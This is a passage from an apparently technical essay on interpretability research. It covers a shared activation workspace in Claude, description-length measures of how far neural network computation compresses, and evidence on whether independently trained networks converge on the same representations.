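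The editing method might instead have caused the failures, since it could change how the model responds to the words "Eiffel Tower" without changing any central record of where the tower is.

Newer experiments change a model's activations while it runs, instead of its weights, and some of these changes carry over to related questions.

### A shared workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words but had not. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working separately, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read.

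Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)],

where h_ℓ(t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final(t′) for the last layer's activations at the same or a later position. E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output stage gives one direction in the activations for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what it happens to say in one context. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

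One prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

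The same swap can affect many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

This is what one would expect if several processes read from a common store, but it doesn't overturn the ROME result. The swap changes which country the model is currently processing, whereas ROME changes a stored fact about the Eiffel Tower. Many processes could read the same label, "France", and each still use its own stored facts about the country. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

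### How far the workspace matches Ruthenis's store

Some routine tasks don't depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in the J-space in every case, including the continuation task, which didn't depend on it.

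In another test, the model continued a passage with line breaks at a regular width, which requires some measure of line length. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping one range of numbers for another didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

Ruthenis's heuristics resemble these routine skills more than they resemble deliberate reasoning. The workspace therefore looks more like what his planner would read from than what his heuristics would. His own neuroscience argument points the same way. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's model of consciousness, in which the brain pools information at certain moments and otherwise leaves it in separate compartments, where fairly primitive heuristics act on it. That fits Claude's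 results well, but it is hard to reconcile with heuristics that all read from one pooled world model. (Dehaene has since examined the Claude study himself. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, explain that the Anthropic report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.)

Routine skills may still share a store of information that the lens can't detect. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the rest divides into self-contained modules. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-word name.

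The workspace is also small, typically holding about 25 active word directions at once. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point. The J-space is therefore closer to a scratchpad for whatever is relevant at the moment than to Ruthenis's world model, which contains everything the agent knows.

A chess position would be hard to find with the lens, because it shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. A readout of "rook", "knight", "d4" and "g6" wouldn't show which piece is on which square. To find the board inside Claude, a researcher would probably need probes for each square, as in the Othello and chess networks.

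### A direct test of the chess example

The chess benchmarks measure playing strength and the legality of moves, and the swaps in Claude involve facts, languages and counts. Neither separates the effect of chess information on a move from the effect of everything else. A direct test would use one general model and pair every board in a set with every conversation in another set.

Let P(m | b, c) be the probability that the model plays move m on board b after conversation c. The difference between two situations is

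D = ½ Σₘ |P(m | b, c) − P(m | b′, c′)|,

which is 0 if the model plays the same moves with the same probabilities and 1 if it never plays the same move in both. Changing only the board measures the effect of chess information, and changing only the conversation measures the effect of the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model plays a knight fork 70 percent of the time after a chat about gardening and 67 percent of the time after a heated argument, when it plays one other move correspondingly more often. Then D is 0.03. If moving the enemy queen out of the knight's reach lowers the fork's frequency to 10 percent, D is at least 0.60. Changing the conversation would then have at most a twentieth of the effect of moving the queen.

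| What the experimenter changes | Expected effect on the move if chess heuristics are narrow |
|---|---|
| A piece involved in the fork | Large |
| A distant pawn that doesn't affect the fork | Little or none |
| Small talk about gardening | None |
| A remark that the opponent is a beginner or is distracted | Possible, through the forecast of their replies |
| The same remark, with the forecast held fixed | None |

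The last row is the conditional independence test proposed earlier for a chess game played during an argument. The experimenter would first find, probably with a probe, the activations that carry the model's forecast of the opponent's replies. They would then patch in the values from a neutral conversation and see whether the move returns to normal.

The test would need several controls. Kolasani and colleagues found that chess performance varies widely with the format of the conversation and the prompt, so an argument should count only if it changes the move more than a rewording of the same length does. The model should see the full board at every turn, so that errors in tracking the board aren't mistaken for errors in choosing a move. The test should count unreadable replies and illegal moves separately. It should also treat positions with two nearly equal moves separately, because a tiny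 influence could change the choice.

The experimenter should also begin without written reasoning, because a model that writes before it moves can write about the argument and the board together, as Ruthenis's planner would. If the conversation then changes the move, the planner may have overridden a narrow heuristic. To test the heuristics themselves, the experimenter would have to find a component that responds to forks, for example, and measure whether its activation changes with the conversation while the board stays the same.

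## Measuring how far a network's computation compresses

A chess heuristic that ignored the conversation around it could still apply a very long rule to the board. Description length includes both the rule and its exceptions. Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle prefer the model with the shortest total.

Several methods now produce related figures for networks that do other tasks. These figures suggest that a small part of a network's machinery is enough to process any one input, but that a full description of the machinery may be about as long as the network.

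### Paying for a rule and its mistakes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit some data in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model of the data, then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the data. The total length is

L = L(model) + L(data given model).

A more detailed model makes the first term longer and the second shorter, so a detail is worth including only if it removes more bits from the second term than it adds to the first.

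The data here are a network's evaluations of chess positions, recorded in steps of 1/32 of a standard deviation as in the Stockfish example. Encoding them without a model takes about 7.05 bits per position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule using only material explains 50 percent of the variance, and that adding mobility raises this to 52 percent. Defining material takes 100 bits of program, and defining mobility takes 200 because the program has to work out which squares each piece attacks.

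Each feature also needs a weight. Storing the weight to many decimal places would waste bits, since the data determine it only roughly. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a weight fitted to n examples in an ordinary statistical model takes about ½ log₂ n bits. That is 5 bits for 1,000 positions and 6.6 bits for 10,000.

| Positions | Rule | Stating the rule (bits) | Correcting it (bits) | Total (bits) |
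|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 7,047 | 7,047 |
| 1,000 | Material | 105 | 6,547 | 6,652 |
| 1,000 | Material and mobility | 310 | 6,518 | 6,828 |
| 10,000 | None | 0 | 70,471 | 70,471 |
| 10,000 | Material | 107 | 65,471 | 65,578 |
| 10,000 | Material and mobility | 313 | 65,176 | 65,489 |

Including mobility saves ½ log₂(0.50/0.48), or about 0.029 bits, per position. The total saving exceeds the bits needed to describe mobility itself only after about 7,000 positions, so including it makes the description longer for 1,000 positions and shorter for 10,000.

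The break-even point depends on the vocabulary. If the sender and receiver already shared a library of 256 chess features, naming mobility would take 8 bits instead of 200, and using it would shorten the total message after about 420 positions. Measuring length by the shortest program in a general-purpose computer language limits this dependence, because switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But that amount may be larger than a short chess rule, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Practical figures are therefore upper bounds, relative to some vocabulary.

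The tolerated error matters just as much. If the receiver accepts errors with half the variance of the evaluations, the material rule needs no corrections, the whole description takes little more than 100 bits, and adding mobility never shortens the description, however many positions there are.

### Choosing a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder also provides a two-part description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat it as a way to send a network's activations. For each input, the sender lists the active features and their strengths, and the receiver rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, an input costs at most about

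L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its cost per input shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

Researchers usually prefer autoencoders with few active features per input. Taken to the extreme, this preference favours a dictionary with a separate feature for every input, which is a lookup table. Counting the bits needed to specify the active features discourages this, because picking one feature out of an enormous dictionary takes many bits.

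Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a small language model. A published autoencoder for one of its layers has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time, so encoding each token (a word or word fragment) takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. They calculate that using a separate feature for every possible 128-token text would take 13,993 bits, although their own formula gives about 2,006. With either figure, the published autoencoder has the shortest code.

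Its advantage depends heavily on how much error is tolerated, though. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the autoencoder reproduces only 93 percent of the variance in the activations. If the errors follow a bell curve and are spread evenly over the 768 activations, correcting them to the original precision would take about 3,900 bits, bringing the total to about 5,300. That is barely fewer than sending the activations directly would take.

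Description length can also help decide which concepts should have their own feature. Suppose that a tenth of a player's knight moves give check and a tenth attack the queen. A dictionary could have one feature for each, with both active for a fork, or it could add a third feature that replaces both for a fork. The third feature always lowers the average number of active features, but it shortens the description only if checks and attacks on the queen occur together often enough. If they occur independently, forks make up 1 percent of moves, and adding the feature lengthens the description slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per move. If forks make up 9 percent of moves, adding it shortens the description to 0.60 bits per move.

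Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among autoencoders, but only for images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. The features looked like small fragments of digits in autoencoders with more active features, and like almost complete digits in those with fewer. The result is encouraging, but it comes from images rather than a network's activations. Applied to a network, the method would describe each layer's activations but not how the network computes them from the previous layer.

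### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this idea to measure understanding. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, and its length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

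The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and about 8,300 weights, and on average they are right 99.92 percent of the time. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1.

| Proof | Operations to check | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
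|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions measure how much of the network's behaviour the proof still has to check case by case. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, and that among proofs of the same length, those with a more faithful account of the mechanism tended to give a better guarantee.

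The networks are far more accurate than the short proofs can guarantee. Gross and colleagues attribute the gap to "structureless errors". When they subtract the main pattern from a weight matrix, small numbers remain that follow no pattern anyone can identify. These numbers have little effect on accuracy in practice, but a short proof can't cover every combination of them, so it must use the worst case. In some of the cruder proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003 percent. So even a network whose mechanism can be described in one sentence has a part that is hard to describe briefly.

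Researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for modular addition and related operations, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to extending this work to larger models. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a different kind of formal checking at the scale of GPT-2, but only after replacing some attention heads with short programs, so the guarantees apply to the rebuilt model and not the original.

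Chess adds another difficulty, because a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. A move's legality is easy to specify, but in most positions nobody knows how to determine the best move.

### Splitting the weights into components

Michaud and colleagues found no separate neurons for Python, but parameter decomposition looks for combinations of weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour, averaged over inputs. The method worked on toy networks, although Apollo Research reports that it needed a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed several mechanisms. Like the original method, its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input.

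Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

in which component c measures how far the incoming activations point in direction v_c and writes a proportional amount in direction u_c. A second network predicts which components matter at each position in a text. The rest should be removable in any combination, so during training an optimiser searches for the removals that do the most damage.

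Without this requirement, one could take any network, invent a separate component for each training example that reproduces the right output, and declare all the others unimportant. This would use only one component per input but explain nothing. It fails the removal test because leaving some of the "unimportant" components on would ruin the output.

The decomposition of the four-layer model has 9,972 components in use. An average position needs 205 of them, or 2.1 percent. Each component consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 components contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the 28 million in the original matrices. All 9,972 components together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full set may be larger than the original matrices.

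The description is also approximate. Keeping only the components with any predicted importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. When an optimiser searched for damaging removals, the output changed moderately with 20 steps of search and drastically with 320. Some of the components counted as unimportant therefore matter in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack. They also haven't explained how components interact through the network's nonlinear functions. They would like to shorten the computation itself, and describe the length of the weights used as "merely a proxy measure" for its length.

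### A component for one language

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) provides the closest analogue to a chess component. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same four-layer model but decomposed only what it needs for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 components, about a sixth as many as in the full decomposition. A model built from only these components behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and on every other programming language they tried.

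Many of the 1,638 components are also active on text other than CSS, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove the skill cleanly by deleting them all. They found some specialised components, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these made the model worse at CSS and barely affected its performance on other languages. If chess skill in a language model has the same structure, it would consist of a few components of its own and many that other skills also use. That would be less separation than Ruthenis suggests, but more than Michaud and colleagues found by looking at neurons.

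An even narrower skill shows that a mechanism can take much longer to describe than the behaviour it produces. Python programmers almost always follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". One line describes both habits, but the four-layer model needed 77 components for them, about 32 of which were used for both.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to activations and back). They swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np" while its other predictions barely changed. The decomposition was never trained to allow such swaps, so this is strong evidence that it had found components the model uses for this task.

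The components in a full decomposition are less certain. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from a different random start, matching components had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token.

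Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. They tied each component to a feature in the network's activations and trained the components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix being decomposed instead of the network's final output. This let them work with models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, although their comparison with other methods covered only one matrix in each of three models. In a separate case study, they linked components from attention heads in several layers to recover a circuit that earlier researchers had described. They dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, after finding that it gave mixed or worse results. Without it, their method has less protection against components that reproduce the output in a way the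 network doesn't.

### Compressibility and the geometry of the loss

Many of a network's weights may not need precise values. If a wide range of weight settings gives nearly the same predictions, specifying the weights approximately saves bits. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant weights, relates the number of bits saved to the shape of this range.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained network whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

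ε^λ,

where λ is called the local learning coefficient. (The exact formula may include a logarithmic factor.) Specifying the network to within this tolerance takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. In an ordinary model with d weights, λ equals d/2. Setting ε to 1/n then gives the price of ½ log₂ n bits per weight from the chess example.

Redundancy among weights lowers λ. Suppose a programmer accidentally includes material twice in a chess evaluation rule, with weights a and b. Only a + b affects the evaluation, so λ is ½ instead of 1, and describing both weights takes no more bits than describing one.

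Urdshals and colleagues tested this relationship on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They rounded each model's weights to fewer possible values until its loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the precision at that point with an estimate of λ. For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, the two rose together almost linearly over much of training (r² = 0.98). The models generally became harder to compress as they learned more.

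This method has measured a larger complete network than any of the others, but it gives only one number for the whole network. It can't show which weights are used to play chess or whether a heuristic inside the network has a short description. The fit also leaves out some stages of training, and a 0.5 rise in the loss is a large drop in performance to accept. Nobody knows the true value of λ for large transformers, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates are sensitive to the estimation settings.

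### Grandmaster play in a few hundred megabytes

A network's size sets an upper limit on the description length of its behaviour, since the weights and the code to run them are enough to reproduce every output. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained three chess networks to play without search. The largest, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. It scored lower against other programs, perhaps because programs exploit weaknesses that people miss. Larger networks did better on every measure of strength.

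| Weights | Size at 32 bits per weight | Size at 8 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 36 MB | 9 MB |
| 136 million | 544 MB | 136 MB |
| 270 million | 1,080 MB | 270 MB |

If rounding each weight to 8 bits doesn't spoil the play, 270 megabytes are enough to specify grandmaster-level moves. A table with a move for every legal position would need an estimated 5 × 10⁴⁴ entries, so in this sense chess skill compresses enormously. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a similarly sized network (240 million weights) that also detects trapped pieces and fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that a stronger side can't break through.

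The limit may be very loose, because search can replace stored knowledge with computation. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by exhaustive search, but it would be impossibly slow. The 270-million-weight network learned by imitating a program that searches. The size of the smallest description therefore depends on how much computation is allowed, as well as on the vocabulary and the tolerated error.

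A small network still isn't a short explanation. At one byte per character, 270 megabytes would fill about 500 books, and even 9 megabytes would fill more than a dozen. Someone who read all 500 would have a list of numbers with no indication of which ones detect a fork. To learn what the network would do in a new position, they would have to carry out its calculations. The networks that find the largest of four numbers fit in about 33 kilobytes, and Gross and colleagues still could not account for everything in them.

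Compressing the file further may make it harder to read. A dense code in which every number depends on every other could be shorter but useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore want an explanation to be short and also built from features that people can understand separately, so that the meaning of several features together is the sum of their individual meanings.

### Components that nobody would name

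Human-compatibility requires the components that compress well to match concepts people have, but description length doesn't guarantee this. In the chess example, suppose some strange feature of the position also takes 200 bits to define but raises the explained variance from 50 to 60 percent. It would make up for those 200 bits after about 1,300 positions, much sooner than mobility would, even if no chess player had ever thought of it.

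Researchers often use an intruder test to check whether components make sense. A language model sees several passages that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. With five passages, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues' components did about as well as the features from two leading methods for decomposing activations, once the researchers ignored cases where a component had very little importance. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, Cao and colleagues' method scored 62 percent and Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 20 percent. This suggests that the earlier method doesn't transfer easily to larger models, though the developers of the rival method made the comparison.

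A good score means the passages have something in common, but it needn't be a concept people use. Some of Bushnaq and colleagues' components match familiar categories, such as conjunctions, punctuation or the word "it". Others depend on a token's position in the text, and the automatic labels missed this for at least two of them. In some decompositions, a component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along its input direction or against it. The indentation component that works only in CSS is easy to describe, but few people would have thought to name it.

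A chess network would allow a more direct test. Stockfish's 13 handwritten features appear to explain about three quarters of the variance in its network's evaluations. Researchers could look for 13 other features that take as many bits to define but are unrelated to human chess vocabulary, then compare the total description lengths. If the new features gave no shorter a description, this would support the claim that the network's evaluation compresses around human concepts. A much shorter description would mean that the evaluation still compresses well, but around features that chess players have no words for.

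## Comparing networks trained independently

A network's chess evaluation might compress equally well whether it is described using features that players know or features nobody has named. Two networks could then learn different features, even if both evaluations had short descriptions. Researchers therefore have to compare independently trained networks to find out whether they converge on the same features.

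Comparisons of independently trained networks have found real agreement, mostly about which things are alike. The agreement is much weaker on fine distinctions, at least between networks trained on text and those trained on images. It is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from human data or similar network designs.

### How to compare two networks

Researchers can't compare activations unit by unit, because the 50th unit in one network has no reason to match the 50th in another. Instead they give both networks the same items and compare how each network arranges them. One common measure uses nearest neighbours. For each item i, the researcher lists the k items with the most similar activations in network A, does the same for network B, and counts the overlap. The score is the average over all n items:

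score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose, for example, that network A sees pictures of six things, network B reads captions for the same pictures, and k is 2.

| Item | Neighbours in A (pictures) | Neighbours in B (captions) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Eagle, penguin | Eagle, penguin | 2 |
| Eagle | Robin, aeroplane | Robin, penguin | 1 |
| Penguin | Robin, eagle | Robin, eagle | 2 |
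| Car | Bus, aeroplane | Bus, aeroplane | 2 |
| Bus | Car, aeroplane | Car, aeroplane | 2 |
| Aeroplane | Eagle, bus | Car, bus | 1 |

The lists share 10 of 12 places, so the score is 0.83. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) = 0.40 on average, because each list contains two of the five other items. The disagreement comes from network A placing the eagle near the aeroplane, perhaps because both have outstretched wings.

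This score ignores distances. Network B could place the penguin much further from the robin without changing the score, as long as the lists stayed the same. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the sizes of all the pairwise similarities.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

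In a comparison of 78 vision models, those able to solve more tasks were more similar to one another. A second comparison, between language models and vision models, used captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

The highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, about 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

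"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to keep converging. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

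log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

For example, if apples and the colour red each appear in 10 percent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 2 percent, the value is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

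Real captions don't meet this condition. Many pictures fit "a dog on a beach", and no picture quite conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two sources share limits how far networks trained on them can agree.

### How much similarity survives closer measurement

Larger networks can appear more similar even if their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. Measures such as CKA give positive scores to unrelated representations, and these scores rise as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs (900 for two 30-layer networks), which makes a high score by chance more likely.

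To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole search for the best match many times. They took the score that shuffled data exceeded only about 5 percent of the time as a threshold and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

counting anything below the threshold as zero. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on who is near whom, but not on distances or the overall layout, and they present this as a refinement of the 2024 hypothesis. The weakness of the CKA trend was not entirely new. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a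 very weak trend with that measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole layout and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the researchers connected all the items in each network with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins them all, and counted the links shared by two networks' trees. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally increased with model size.

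They then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10 percent difference in length cut a link's credit to 39 percent, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the tree score to 35 percent. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6 percent, and larger models had a less clear advantage.

This is good evidence that relations between items match more closely across networks than distances do. It is weaker evidence that the overall layout matches, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half the tree, so the tree score is partly a local measure too.

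### Coarse agreement and fine distinctions

The original test also used only 1,024 items. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours are then about 1 percent of the collection, which is a fairly coarse neighbourhood. If the collection has only a few cars, the same car may be the nearest match in both a vision model and a language model because there are few alternatives. With millions of items, the nearest match in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

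When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between text and images, based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole drop. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when the neighbourhood always covered the nearest 1 percent of the collection.

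The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model also weakened. With a million items and ten neighbours, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely. Even in the original small collection, recent language models matched it less well than the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

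Longer captions improved agreement between text and image models only up to about 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the level that two vision models reach with each other. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, agreement on the order of distances within a class reached 77 to 85 percent of the level for two vision models, compared with 51 to 58 percent across all the photographs.

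The trade-off between compression and fine distinctions may explain part of the pattern. The ImageNet photographs in this test fall into 1,000 classes of 50. Identifying a photograph's class takes about 10 bits, and identifying the photograph within its class takes another 5.6. Knowing that something is a car helps with so many predictions that almost any learner should find the class worth storing. The value of further detail depends on the learner's task. A vision model may need the car's pose, a language model seldom does, and a mechanic may care more about the engine. A person and a language model could therefore share the concept of a car and still disagree about which cars are most alike.

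The natural abstraction hypothesis roughly predicts agreement on broad categories, since a natural abstraction leaves out most detail by definition, so disagreement about car poses does little to refute it. But an AI system that shares only broad categories with people could misunderstand an instruction that depends on a fine distinction.

### Translating without a dictionary

Networks that all work with text agree more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They never showed the translator the same text embedded by both models. The theorems on natural latents show when one learner's concept must be a function of another's, but not how to find that function.

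They embedded a million short texts with one model and a different million with the other. The translator converts embeddings from either model into a shared space and then into the other model's format. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make that network misclassify them. Translating an embedding there and back must also return roughly the original, and embeddings that were close together must stay close. In one pair of models, removing any of these requirements cut the share of correct matches from 91 percent to zero.

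Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the same text. They compared it with 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia-based texts and medical records, and 800 for the tweets.

| Models | Wikipedia-based texts | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

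GTE and Stella are an easy case because both build on the same earlier language model, and Jha and colleagues could match their embeddings perfectly without translating them. Granite and GTR are better evidence because their embeddings matched no better than chance before translation. The translator could succeed on this pair only because their embeddings had similar shapes.

The poor results on some medical records show that a translator trained on one kind of text doesn't always work on another. Translations from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, found the right match between 0 and 72 percent of the time, depending on the other model. Training was unstable enough that Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Their experiment shows that a good translation often exists between text models, but it doesn't show that a single map covers everything those models represent.

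### Matching individual features

An embedding combines many features, so two embeddings could match even if the networks represent different concepts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared features from sparse autoencoders. It paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another whose activations rose and fell most similarly on the same text. It then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs that shared no strongly activating token, and cases where several features matched the same one. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs.

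They then checked whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models. For one pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a measure of how well directions match after each space is transformed gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A measure based on the distances between features gave 0.195, compared with close to zero for random pairings. As in the comparison of text and images, agreement looked much weaker when the measure took distances into account.

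Some groups of related features matched especially well. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on the first measure, while random pairings of the same features averaged 0.15. Features for countries also matched in the Pythia models, but not clearly in a pair of Gemma models.

The high scores apply to a selected minority of features, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that many features appear in only one autoencoder. Some of these unmatched features may reflect the autoencoders' failures rather than differences between the models. The comparison covers only models that tokenize text the same way, and most pairs are of models from the same family. It gives fairly good evidence of partial overlap between similar language models, but little evidence about learners of different kinds.

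### The world, human data or similar designs

Networks might agree because any good learner would discover the same structure in the world. They might also agree because people produced their training data, or because researchers build and train them in similar ways.

Colours show why these explanations are hard to separate. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours. The language models must have learned their arrangement from text, but people with colour vision wrote that text, and people also chose what to photograph.

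Similar designs can't fully explain the similarities between networks, because a network's design contains no information about which caption belongs to which picture. But design can still affect how a network organises what it learns, and all 204 pairs in the study by You and colleagues consisted of transformers. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit existing computer chips, so today's networks are a narrow sample of possible learners.

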